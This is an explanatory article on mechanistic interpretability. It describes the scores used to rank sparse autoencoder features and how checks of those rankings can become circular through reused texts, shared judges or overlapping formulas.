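# Checking rankings of sparse autoencoder features with independent measures

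## Sparse autoencoder features and the scores used to rank them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand, called features. One SAE can yield anywhere from a few hundred features to many millions, usually far more than anyone will read through, so researchers rank the features by a score and study the highest-ranked ones. Checking whether those features deserve the attention requires a measure other than the score used to rank them. This kind of work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does from the computations inside it.

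### From an activation vector to features and back

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes an activation vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that later layers work on. The units that produce these numbers, called neurons, are hard to interpret individually because they tend to respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which did much to establish sparse autoencoders for language models, described a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more properties of text than it has neurons, and gives each property its own direction in the space of activation vectors, which is a weighted combination of neurons.

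An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Its input is one activation vector x. Its output is an approximation of the same vector, x̂, which it builds from m numbers that it computes along the way. With the symbols slightly simplified, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the two steps as follows:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

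The first line is the encoder. W is a matrix with one row for each of the m features, and b and c are lists of constants that the SAE learns in training. Multiplying row i by x − b gives a number that is large if x points in the direction of that row. The encoder then adds the constant cᵢ, which in effect sets a threshold for the feature, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. The second line is the decoder. Each feature i has a fixed vector dᵢ with as many entries as x. The decoder multiplies each of these vectors by the encoder's output for that feature and adds up the results.

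Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most of the m numbers at zero. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, gives the standard quantity to minimise as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and the second is a penalty equal to the sum of the feature values, weighted by λ. A common alternative, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) explains that this is attractive because the penalty shrinks all the values and leaves some features that never become active. Neither method trains a feature to represent a particular concept, such as French or irony, so people have to work out what each feature means after training.

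A feature is one of the m learned units, with its row in the encoder and its vector dᵢ in the decoder. Some papers call it a "latent", and papers on images often call it a "neuron". A feature's activation on a token is fᵢ(x). The dictionary is the full set of m features. An activation span is an unbroken run of tokens on which a feature's activation exceeds a stated threshold.

### A feature for the names of months

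A feature that seems to respond to the names of months might, in the sentence "The lease starts in March or April," have an activation of 6 on "March", 0.5 on "or", 5 on "April" and zero on everything else. With a threshold of zero, the sentence contains one activation span of three tokens. Raising the threshold to 1 splits it into two spans of one token each. A span count is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold.

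Suppose that, over a larger body of text, the feature has 1,000 activation spans, of which 900 are names of months, 60 are the verb in "you may leave" and 40 are the verb in "soldiers march". Purity is the degree to which a feature's activations share one concept. Once the concept is named, purity equals precision, the share of activation spans that show the concept, which is 0.9 here. Months on which the feature does not activate lower its recall but do not affect its purity.

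A feature is monosemantic if it activates on one coherent concept and not on several unrelated patterns. Zhang and Wang give an imagined counterexample, a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles. Many cases are less clear, because a feature's purity always depends on the concept it is measured against. If the month feature also fired on "Monday" and "Tuesday", it would be rather impure as a feature for months but quite pure as a feature for calendar words. Zhang and Wang accept that the evidence for monosemanticity depends on how finely one divides concepts. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, observe that researchers have not agreed on how to define or measure monosemanticity.

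A score can also count all activations equally or weight them by size. Jacquier and colleagues, who work with labelled images rather than spans of text, find the most common label among the images that activate a feature, then compute the share of those images that carry it. They compute this share both with all active images counted equally and with each image weighted by its activation. If the month feature has an activation of 6 on every month and 1 on every verb, equal counting gives 0.90, while weighting gives 5,400 out of 5,500, or 0.98. The weighted score describes the feature's strongest responses fairly, but it nearly hides the verbs.

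### Too many features to read

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on one layer of 512 neurons, and used a single run with 4,096 features for their detailed analysis. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, along with published ones of up to a million. If a careful person needs five minutes to examine each feature, a single dictionary for one layer of one model takes 34 weeks of full-time work if it has 16,384 features, and forty years if it has a million.

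Five minutes is also a short time to examine a feature. Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many published SAEs, has one page with the explanation "terms related to rankings and assessments", written by GPT-4o-mini. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature most promotes, including "rank", "ordering" and "sortOrder". It gives the feature's firing frequency, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, as 0.004%, and the sample text as 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. At that frequency, the feature would be active on about 125 of the sample's 3.1 million tokens. To check the explanation properly, someone would have to read most of those 125 places and then look for rankings and assessments on which the feature did not fire.

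Researchers rank sparse autoencoder features using scores that need quite different inputs. The scores also differ, more than is usually acknowledged, in which features they rank highest.

### Size and use

The scores that take the least compute require only the SAE's activations on a body of text. They include firing frequency, the fraction of tokens on which a feature is active, and mean activation, the average of fᵢ(x) over all tokens. Mean activation equals firing frequency multiplied by the feature's average activation on the tokens where it is active, so a feature can have a high mean because it activates strongly or because it is active on nearly every token.

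In practice, how often a feature activates affects its mean activation more than how strongly it activates. Suppose one token in a thousand is the name of a month, and the month feature has an activation of 6 on each. Its mean activation is 0.006. A vague feature with an activation of 0.5 on half of all tokens has a mean of 0.25, about forty times higher, so it ranks above the month feature. The choice of text matters just as much. The month feature would rank higher on a collection of leases than on a collection of love poems, because leases name months more often.

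Dominance corrects for how much else is going on at the same moment. Zhang and Wang define it as the feature's share of total activation on an input:

ρᵢ(x) = |fᵢ(x)| / (|f₁(x)| + |f₂(x)| + … + |fₘ(x)|)

Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input, and they rank features by their average dominance over inputs. If the month feature has an activation of 6 on the token "March" and all the activations there add up to 60, its dominance is 0.1, which is a lot for one feature among thousands. Its average over all tokens is only about 0.0001, so frequent features still fill the top of the list. Zhang and Wang intend this, because explanations of a model's behaviour through its features will rely mostly on the heavily used ones, and misreading one of those distorts a large part of the explanation. They find that use is very uneven. In SAEs with between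 4,000 and 128,000 features, the ten that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs for more than 30%. The imbalance also tends to grow as SAEs become sparser, as it did for 17 of 18 combinations of architecture and dictionary size among their SAEs for GPT-2 Small.

Unlike firing frequency, mean activation and dominance depend on how a feature is scaled. If fᵢ(x) doubles everywhere and dᵢ shrinks to half its length, the reconstruction x̂ stays the same, but the feature's mean activation doubles and its dominance rises. Activations of different features are therefore comparable only if their decoder vectors have equal length. Jacquier and colleagues, like many others, force every dᵢ to length one during training. A ranking by mean activation or dominance from an SAE without that constraint deserves some suspicion.

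One can also rank features by how strongly they activate on chosen texts only. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can find the right feature for a given concept, includes a score for how prominently the submitted feature activates compared with the rest of the dictionary. A feature that stays inactive receives the worst possible rank, equal to the size of the dictionary. This score takes the concept into account, but a feature that activates strongly on every text will also activate strongly on texts about a particular concept, such as months. To rank such features lower, the score must also use texts without the concept.

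### Contrast between texts with and without the concept

To compute a contrast score, a researcher starts with a set of texts that contain the concept (positives) and a set that do not (negatives). The researcher reduces the feature's activations on each text to one number, such as the highest or average activation over its tokens, and then compares the numbers for the two sets.

The simplest comparison subtracts one mean from the other. Karvonen and colleagues choose features by comparing mean activations in this way for one of their tests, before they train a small classifier on the winners. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size in statistics, divides the difference by the spread of the numbers:

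d = (mean₊ − mean₋) / s, with s² = ((n₊ − 1)s₊² + (n₋ − 1)s₋²) / (n₊ + n₋ − 2)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative texts, and s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations within each set. Dividing by s makes the score independent of the length of the decoder vectors, but it can also reverse the ranking of features. For example, one feature might have a mean of 6 on positives and 1 on negatives, with a pooled standard deviation of 5, while another has means of 0.02 and 0, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.01. The first ranks higher by difference in means (5 against 0.02), but the second ranks higher by Cohen's d (2 against 1). A high d therefore indicates a consistent difference, but the activations may be so small that they hardly affect the model.

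AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) discards the sizes and looks only at order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(a₊ > a₋) + ½ P(a₊ = a₋)

A feature whose activation is unrelated to the concept gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the concept perfectly gets 1. *SAEScientist-Bench* converts AUROC into a selectivity score, 100 × max(0, 2 AUROC − 1), which is 0 at chance and 100 at perfect separation. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of features in models of satellite data, uses a folded AUROC, which counts a feature that is reliably weaker on the concept as much as one that is reliably stronger. This is sensible for finding which features carry information about the concept, but it would be odd for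 finding a feature that responds to months, because a feature that is reliably weaker on months would also score highly.

A high AUROC does not imply high purity. A feature that fires on 40% of the month texts and on none of the others is perfectly pure, but its AUROC is 0.4 + 0.6 × ½, or 0.70. Another feature that fires on 95% of the month texts and, more weakly, on 30% of the others has an AUROC of about 0.97. If there are equally many texts of each kind, about a quarter of the texts on which this second feature fires contain no month. SAE features are silent most of the time, so ties at zero are common, and silence on texts with the concept lowers AUROC far more than weak activity on texts without it.

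The scores also depend on the choice of negatives, because they measure how well a feature separates two sets of text that the researcher chose. If the positives are business letters and the negatives are poems, a feature for formal salutations may beat the month feature on both Cohen's d and AUROC. If the negatives contain no phrases like "you may leave" and no marching soldiers, the scores won't show that the month feature also responds to these.

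### Similarity among the inputs that activate a feature

Contrast scores also require somebody to name the concept in advance, which is awkward when the point of an SAE is to discover concepts nobody thought of. The MonoSemanticity score, or MonoScore for short, avoids this. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed it for models that process images, on the idea that a feature with one meaning should be active on inputs that resemble one another. (Zhang and Wang use the same short name for a different quantity, an average of scores from a language-model judge.)

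The calculation has four steps. Take N varied images, and use a separate pretrained network, the image encoder, to turn each into a vector. For every pair of images n and m, compute the cosine similarity sₙₘ of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1; call the rescaled values ãₙ. Finally, average the similarities over all pairs of different images, giving each pair the weight ãₙãₘ:

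MonoScore = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* states the score this way, following the released code. The formula printed by Pach and colleagues divides by N(N − 1), the number of pairs, whereas the code divides by the sum of the weights. If ten of 1,000 images fully activate a feature and have similarities of 0.9 with one another, and the rest do not activate it, the code's version gives 0.9 and the printed version gives less than 0.0001. Nearly all pairs have weight zero but still count in the printed version's denominator, so that version would rank features mostly by how often they fire. The scores of up to 1.00 that Pach and colleagues report for individual features fit only the code's version.

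Even in that version, a feature that is equally active on every input scores the average similarity of the whole sample, not zero. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* calls this average the uniform level. It was 0.262 for the satellite images in that study, and 0.008 for a variant of the score that measures closeness on the globe instead of similarity between images. A score of 0.3 would therefore be only slightly above the uniform level in the first case, but far above it in the second.

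The uniform level depends largely on the outside encoder. Some encoders place all their vectors in a narrow cone, so any two images get similar vectors. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity of image pairs in one collection at 0.52 under the encoder CLIP, 0.33 under BLIP2 and 0.07 under DINOv3, and the MonoScores they computed with these encoders followed the same order. They propose a replacement that needs no encoder. It measures the similarity of two images as the number of SAE features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. However, it favours features that always appear with the same other features. For example, a feature for beaks has an advantage over one for the colour red, because beaks are seldom seen without feathers and wings.

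Pach and colleagues left the extension of MonoScore to text for later work, noting that a word, unlike an image, often needs context to be understood. The month feature, for example, fires on passages from leases, weather reports and obituaries, which have little in common apart from the month. An encoder that compares whole passages would give them low similarity, so the feature would score low even though it represents a single concept. A feature that fires on one stock phrase in website footers would score very high. Applied to text in this way, MonoScore favours features that fire in narrow contexts, whether or not they represent a single concept.

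Researchers also rank features by scores from a language-model judge. In *Llama Scope* (2024), for example, GPT-4o read the 20 contexts that activated a feature most strongly and rated the feature from 1 (not comprehensible) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). *ScopeSAE* (2026) also gives GPT-4o a feature's top-activating contexts, and GPT-4o returns a description, a trigger type and an interpretability score.

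### Importance to the model's predictions

A feature can be perfectly clear and make no difference to anything the model does. Ablation importance addresses this by removing the feature and measuring the damage. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the importance of feature j as

Iⱼ = L(x̂ with fⱼ = 0) − L(x̂)

L is the model's cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. To compute Iⱼ, one runs the model on some text with the activation vector x replaced by the SAE's reconstruction x̂, then runs it again with the term fⱼ(x)dⱼ left out of the sum, and compares the losses. Both runs include the SAE, so its general inaccuracy cancels out. The method needs the language model, the SAE and unlabeled text, and it requires an additional run for every feature. Delisle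 and Tan report that removing a single feature can raise the perplexity of GPT-2 by 17%. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so this is a rise of about 0.16 in L.

Delisle and Tan note that researchers have used such rankings to choose features when tracing which parts of a model produce a behaviour, and to find features that cause a classifier to make errors. The rankings are appealing because the score is based on what the model does and doesn't require anyone to judge what a feature means. But the score still depends on how often a feature fires, because it is averaged over tokens. If removing the month feature has an effect of 0.5 on one token in a thousand, its importance is 0.0005, half that of a feature whose removal has an effect of 0.002 on every second token. Duplicates also lower each other's scores. If there are two near-copies of the month feature, the model may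 still recognise the month when one is removed, so both look less important than a single copy would have.

A less obvious problem comes from the way the decoder sums feature vectors. Two features may have vectors that point in partly opposite directions, so that each cancels some of what the other adds. If one is removed, the part of the other that it had cancelled stays in x̂ and disturbs the model. The loss then rises, perhaps by a lot, even though the removed feature may not have represented anything. Ablation importance therefore measures how much a term matters to this particular sum, which shows how much a concept matters to the model only under favourable conditions.

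### Scores from the weights alone

All the scores so far depend on a choice of text or images. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, do without it. They use the fact that a language model already contains two vectors for every token v in its vocabulary. The embedding e(v) is what the model puts in at the start when it reads the token, and the unembedding u(v) is what it compares its final state with in order to decide how likely the token is to come next. If wᵢ is the feature's row in the encoder, the two comparisons are

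inᵢ(v) = wᵢ · e(v)

outᵢ(v) = norm(dᵢ) · u(v)

where norm stands for the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. Tokens with a high inᵢ tend to switch the feature on, and tokens with a high outᵢ are those it makes more likely when active. For the month feature one would hope to find "March", "April" and the rest at the head of both lists.

Liu and Deng considered 23 measures for turning a list into a score and chose three. Levenshtein similarity is high if few single-letter edits turn one of the ten top tokens into another. Cosine similarity is high if the model's embeddings of these tokens point in similar directions. Entropy, taken over the top 100 tokens, is low if the feature's effect falls on one token or very few. Liu and Deng set a cutoff for each measure and call a feature semantic if it passes all three. For the output list, each cutoff is the measure's median in the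 layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

The combination suits some concepts much better than others. Changing "http" to "https" takes one edit, but changing "March" to "July" takes five. A feature that promoted all twelve months equally would do poorly on spelling, and also on entropy, because its effect is spread over twelve tokens. A feature for the single word "March" in its various capitalisations would do better on both. One of the Gemma-2-9B features that Liu and Deng show as having passed all three tests has top tokens that are similar in spelling rather than meaning, such as "Ex", "EX", "exh", "EXC" and "eks".

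The share of features that pass also depends on the layer and on which of the two lists is used. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that pass on the output side starts near zero in the early layers and climbs to over 50% in the last. On the input side, it starts very high and is negligible after the first third of the model. Ranking features from all layers together by their output lists would therefore mostly sort them by layer. Some features have no informative list on either side. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can have a precise effect on attention, the mechanism through which one token draws information from others, without aligning with any recognisable token. A feature that marked whichever month in a contract was the deadline might be an example, and a score based on token lists would rank it near the bottom.

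## How a ranking can appear to confirm itself

Researchers who rank features by one of these scores usually use a second number to show that the top features are good. The second number supports the ranking only if it could have come out badly. In circular validation, a bad result is unlikely because the ranking method helped produce the evidence. This happens with SAE features in four ways. The researcher may select and evaluate the features on the same texts. The second number may share part of its formula with the ranking score. The researcher may use the same judge or the same explanation for both numbers. Or another property of the features, such as how often they fire, may raise both numbers.

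Reusing texts is the best understood of these problems, because we can calculate how large an apparent effect it produces when there is no real effect. It is also the only one that using new texts solves.

### The best of 16,384 irrelevant features

Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 features and that none of them has anything to do with sarcasm. A researcher who doesn't know this collects 50 sarcastic texts and 50 sincere ones, computes Cohen's d for every feature and keeps the 100 highest. The true d of every feature is zero, but estimates from samples of this size scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about

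√(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2

The largest of 16,384 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about four standard deviations above the mean, so the top feature will have a d near 0.8. The top 100 will average about 0.57, and the hundredth will have a d of about 0.5. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. A chart of activations on the sarcastic and sincere texts would look persuasive for any of the 100. On fresh texts, the same 100 features would have an average d of about zero.

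The calculation assumes that the estimates for different features are independent and close to normal, which is not quite true of an SAE. Near-copies of a feature have similar estimates, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky result, which tends to lower the figures. Features that rarely fire have estimates that are far from normal. For example, if a feature fires equally strongly on five of the 100 texts, there is a 3% chance that all five are sarcastic. That result would give a d of 0.47, but the normal approximation puts the chance of a d that high at 1%. The figures are therefore rough, but the effect would still occur without these assumptions.

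A real dictionary will contain some features that do respond to the concept, and selection exaggerates their measured effects too. If the true values of d are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, the top 100 will average about 0.8 on the texts used to select them and about 0.4 on new texts. The ranking is then informative, but half of the apparent effect is due to chance.

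Using more texts quickly reduces the problem. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, sampled 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary ones, ranked features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. The average d of those 100 features was between 0.675 and 1.043, depending on the model, the layer and the source of the reasoning texts. With that many texts, chance alone would produce an average of about 0.13 for the top 100 in a dictionary of 16,384 features, and less than 0.15 in one of 65,536, the largest for which they report these averages. Nearly all of the difference they found would therefore reappear in new texts of the same kind.

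### Double dipping and its remedies

Statisticians and neuroscientists call using the same data for selection and evaluation "double dipping". The standard warning in neuroscience is a 2009 article by Kriegeskorte and colleagues on circular analysis. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with biological neurons. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on firing rates, so they split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and now the rates of the neurons that started low seem to have increased. Some of those neurons had low rates at the first measurement only by chance, and their rates would have gone up without any treatment.

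This mistake can occur even when a classifier is tested on people left out of its training. *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* (Verstynen and Körding, 2021) re-examined a study that had used brain scans to tell 17 people with suicidal thoughts from 17 without, with a reported accuracy of 91%. The original study tested its classifier each time on a person left out of the training. But the classifier used only 6 of 30 words and 5 of about 25 brain regions, and Verstynen and Körding concluded, without having all of the original code, that the study had chosen these using everyone's data, including that of the person being tested. With all the words and regions, the accuracy was 41%, which is worse than guessing.

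An SAE study would repeat this mistake if it used results on its held-out texts to choose the layer or the activation threshold. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also applies the rule to the choice of test, which researchers must not base on the data they run it on. That study set one of its training parameters using separate pilot runs, registered its main comparisons in advance, and labelled as exploratory any comparison designed after seeing earlier results.

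Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, review the remedies statisticians have developed. In one of their simulations, they pick the largest of many estimates and put an ordinary 90% confidence interval around it. Selection does the most harm when the signal is weak. The interval contains the true value less than 1% of the time when there is no real signal, but 89% of the time when the signal is strong, because luck then has little effect and the right candidate is almost always picked.

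They argue that an interval should have conditional coverage. For an SAE, this means that among all the samples of text in which a particular feature ranks first, a 90% interval should contain that feature's true d at least 90% of the time. One way to achieve this is to compute the interval from the distribution of the winner's estimate, conditional on its having won. This is a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's value. In the sarcasm example, suppose that the best feature has an estimated d of 0.80 and the next 0.75, a typical gap. The ordinary 90% interval for the winner runs from 0.47 to 1.13. The conditional interval runs from about −1.6 to 1.0, which gives the required coverage but is too wide to be of much use. The method also needs a selection rule that can be written down, so it can't be applied to a feature that somebody noticed while browsing.

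The other way is to split the texts, select features on one part and compute ordinary intervals on the rest. Neufeld and colleagues show that this also gives conditional coverage, however informal the selection was. The texts used for selection don't contribute to the final estimate, but text is usually easy to get for SAE research, so splitting seems the better choice unless examples of the concept are rare.

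### Texts that differ in more than the concept

Fresh texts help because chance patterns differ from one sample to the next. But anything that stays the same across samples, such as how two kinds of text differ, will produce the same misleading agreement every time. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, and argues that both can be hard to notice.

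The reasoning features of Ma and colleagues are a good example because chance explains so little of their scores. Texts with written-out reasoning use certain words, such as "wait", "but" and "let", more often than ordinary web text does. A feature that responds only to "wait" will therefore get a high d, both on the original texts and on the next 1,000. It will also score well on AUROC and on the ratio of its firing frequencies in the two sets of text. Ma and colleagues found similar results with these two alternatives, which supports their choice of formula but cannot show what the features respond to.

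The researchers took ordinary texts and inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature. Between 45% and 90% of the top 100 features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, became noticeably more active, with a d of at least 0.2 between the altered and original texts. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because they tried several ways of inserting tokens and classified each feature by its strongest result. Even so, it is far too large to accept the original interpretation unchanged.

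Ma and colleagues also give a reason to expect an SAE to produce such features. In their simplified model, an activation vector for reasoning text consists of a fixed cue of size a in one direction, plus content of typical size b spread at random over many other directions. A sparsity penalty with weight λ shrinks every coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is half of b, this threshold is 0.25b. A cue as large as the content then keeps three quarters of its size. Content spread over 100 directions has coordinates of about 0.1b each, so almost all of them become zero, and the bound that Ma and colleagues prove implies that at most 1.4% of the content's squared size survives. The model leaves out that real SAEs learn their directions in training, so the calculation shows only how a penalty could favour "wait" over the reasoning around it.

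### One judge for the explanation and the check

Between 10% and 55% of the top features in each setting did not respond to the inserted tokens. For a sample of 248 of these features, Ma and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to propose what the feature responded to, to write texts without reasoning that should activate it, and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that they no longer did. Gemini also made the final classification, and it classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini could not invent the activations, because they were measured on the model under study. But it was largely judging its own work when it decided whether a text contained no reasoning or whether a paraphrase preserved the reasoning. A second judge who had not written the texts would make the result more convincing.

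The arrangement worked against the features in that case, but more often it works in their favour. Suppose a judge reads the 20 contexts that most strongly activate the month feature from the previous section. All of them contain the name of a month, so the judge describes the feature as "names of months" and gives it a high interpretability score. If the researcher ranks features by that score and then cites the match between the 20 contexts and the description as evidence for the ranking, the match was guaranteed, because the judge wrote the description from those contexts. Fresh text does not solve this if the researcher again takes the strongest activations, because the verbs "may" in "you may leave" and "march" in "soldiers march" activate the feature too weakly to appear among them.

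*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) objects more generally that using language models to write and score explanations measures how good the explanations are, and cannot distinguish genuine features from spurious patterns. This seems too strong if "genuine" only means that a feature responds to one concept, because an explanation that correctly predicts activations on well-chosen new texts is evidence that the feature does. But the objection is right about cases like the "wait" feature. The explanation "the word wait" would be accurate and score well, but it would not support a ranking of reasoning features.

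### A check built from the same formula

*False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) describes a medical case in which the labels used to check a model can be computed from its inputs. Doctors define sepsis partly by thresholds on measurements such as blood creatinine. Of 22 studies that trained models to predict sepsis, 21 took their labels from such fixed rules, and their datasets contained the measurements used in those rules. In experiments on the liver and kidney parts of the definition, a model with access to the defining measurements reconstructed the rule, and the other inputs contributed nothing. Testing on more patients from the same records would only confirm that the model had learned the rule.

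MonoScore can overlap with an SAE's activations in a similar way. Jacquier and colleagues deliberately compute it with the same image encoder whose output the SAE decomposes. But a feature is active only on images whose vectors point far enough in the direction of its encoder row, so these images all have something in common in the image encoder's output space, whatever they show.

To calculate how much this contributes, suppose every image vector has length one, ignore the constants in the encoder, and let t be the component of each active image along the feature's direction. If the remaining components of different images are unrelated, the cosine similarity of two active images is t² on average. A feature whose active images have t = 0.6 thus gets a MonoScore of about 0.36, and one with t = 0.8 gets about 0.64, even if the images have nothing else in common. A larger t also means a stronger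 activation, so MonoScore would appear to confirm a ranking of features by activation strength. MonoScore does measure how tightly the active images cluster in the encoder's space, but if the encoder places lemons and canaries close together because both are small and yellow, a feature that fires on both will get a high score.

Labels assigned by people provide a check from outside that space. Jacquier and colleagues tested whether an extra sparsity penalty makes TopK features more monosemantic. They chose the penalty strength that gave the highest mean MonoScore on validation images without making the reconstruction worse, then reported MonoScore on separate test images. They also reported class purity, their measure based on each feature's most common label. They computed purity on the same validation images they had used to choose the penalty, but argue that this is harmless because the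 choice did not use labels. They are very probably right, since there were 50,000 images and MonoScore varies smoothly with the strength of the penalty.

The results below are for the penalty that worked better, on ImageNet with 32 active features per image. Purity here counts all active images equally.

| Encoder | MonoScore without penalty | MonoScore with penalty | Purity without penalty | Purity with penalty |
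|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.285 | 0.310 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.244 | 0.384 |

Purity rose with MonoScore for all three encoders. Since it could have failed to rise, this is evidence that the penalty does more than improve the score used to tune it. It is weaker evidence about a ranking of features, because the comparison uses averages over whole dictionaries and does not show whether the features with the highest MonoScores within one dictionary are also the purest.

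The two measures also rank the encoders differently. In every setting without the penalty, the supervised ViT has a lower MonoScore than CLIP but a higher purity when images are weighted in proportion to their activation. With 32 active features, for example, the weighted purities are 0.417 for ViT and 0.290 for CLIP. Each encoder's MonoScore comes from a different space, with its own typical similarity between images, so there is little reason to compare MonoScores across encoders.

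To measure a feature's class purity, Jacquier and colleagues find the most common label among the images that activate it and compute that label's share of the same images, so a feature active on only two images has a purity of at least 0.5. This is a small case of double dipping, which one could avoid by choosing the label on half of the images and computing its share on the other half.

Firing frequency matters more because it limits how pure a feature can be. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, so a feature active on n images can have a purity of at most 50/n. If 32 of 8,192 features are active on each image, the average feature is active on 195 of the 50,000 images, and its purity cannot exceed 0.26. For 64 and 128 active features, the limits are 0.13 and 0.06. The mean purities for the supervised ViT without the penalty were 0.244, 0.127 and 0.065. Mean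 purity can exceed these limits when some features fire more often than others, but the match is close enough to suggest that frequency accounts for much of the level of purity. A feature for dogs in general would have low purity for this reason, since ImageNet divides dogs into many breeds. MonoScore also falls as the number of active features rises, from 0.346 to 0.155 for the same encoder, so part of the agreement between the two measures across these settings may come from frequency alone. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active features, as Jacquier and colleagues do, removes some of this effect, although the penalty could still change how unevenly the features fire.

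### Similarity without an outside encoder

Filus and Pokuciński named their encoder-free replacement for MonoScore the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after a psychological theory in which two things are similar if they share many properties and differ in few. The score uses the SAE's own features as the properties and counts a feature as active on an image if its activation exceeds its mean over the training data. A feature's score, which like MonoScore needs no labels, is the average similarity of up to 1,000 random pairs of images on which the feature is active.

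The score still depends on a representation, which now comes from the dictionary instead of the encoder. Suppose that each image has ten active features and that two images share only the feature under test. They have 19 active features between them, so their similarity is 1/19, or 0.05. If the dictionary also contains three near-copies of that feature, which fire whenever it does, the two images share four of their ten features and their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. The score is almost five times as high for the same images, so a defect in the dictionary would look like an improvement in its features. Filus and Pokuciński recognise that features may fire together for bad reasons, and recommend also checking how much the active images vary in the original model's space.

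The evidence for the score has some of the same circularity. Across individual features, the score's rank correlation with MonoScore was between 0.22 and 0.93, depending on the SAE, and its correlation with the variance of the active images was strongly negative, often below −0.9. But Filus and Pokuciński computed both comparison measures in the space that the SAE decomposes, and used the Tversky score's threshold to decide which images went into the variance. Some of this agreement was bound to appear, because two images with mostly the same active features have similar reconstructions, and in any SAE that reconstructs well, their original vectors will be similar too.

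Their deletion experiment is better evidence because it uses labels. They trained a simple classifier on the SAE's activations, removed the features it relied on most for a given class, and measured how far accuracy on that class fell. Across the 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the mean Tversky score correlated at 0.86 with the fall in accuracy after four features were removed, compared with 0.65 for MonoScore. For DINOv3, which has less of the bias that inflates cosine similarities, the correlations were 0.88 for the Tversky score and 0.89 for MonoScore.

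But the 18 SAEs differed in how many features they allowed to be active, and this number may affect both of the correlated measures. Two images that share only one active feature have a similarity of 0.05 when each image has ten active features, but 0.008 when each has 64. SAEs with fewer active features also tended to lose more accuracy when only a few features were removed, perhaps because each feature carried more of the information. Computing the correlation among SAEs with the same number of active features would settle this, but each comparison would include only six of the 18.

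### Whether a score can define interpretability

If researchers define interpretability as a high MonoScore or a high Tversky score, a ranking by that score is correct by definition. It needs no further check, just as a ranking of people by height needs no evidence that the people at the top are tall. One could argue that researchers are free to choose this definition because interpretability has no agreed meaning, but the ranking would still give no information about whether a reader who looked at the top features would recognise a single concept in each.

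Few researchers seem willing to accept this consequence. Filus and Pokuciński discuss two features of a DINOv3 dictionary. The first is active on islands and musical instruments, and the second on animals, textures, boats and food. The Tversky score ranks the first higher (0.12 against 0.05), while MonoScore gives both about 0.3 and ranks them in the opposite order. Filus and Pokuciński look at the images, find that the second feature is clearly a mixture, and count this in favour of the Tversky score. They are judging the scores by what a person sees in the images, which neither formula includes. If each score simply defined interpretability, both orders would be correct, and the images would be no reason to prefer one.

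Physicists define temperature by a procedure for measuring it. This is not considered circular, because temperature defined this way predicts when ice melts and how gases expand. A score for SAE features could be justified in the same way if it predicted, for example, how well readers can guess where a feature will fire. But the evidence for the score would then come from those predictions, and each predicted outcome would have to be measured independently of the score.

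### A test for independence

Before relying on a second measure, a researcher can test whether it agrees with the ranking in cases where it shouldn't. Each of these tests checks for a different way the two may depend on each other.

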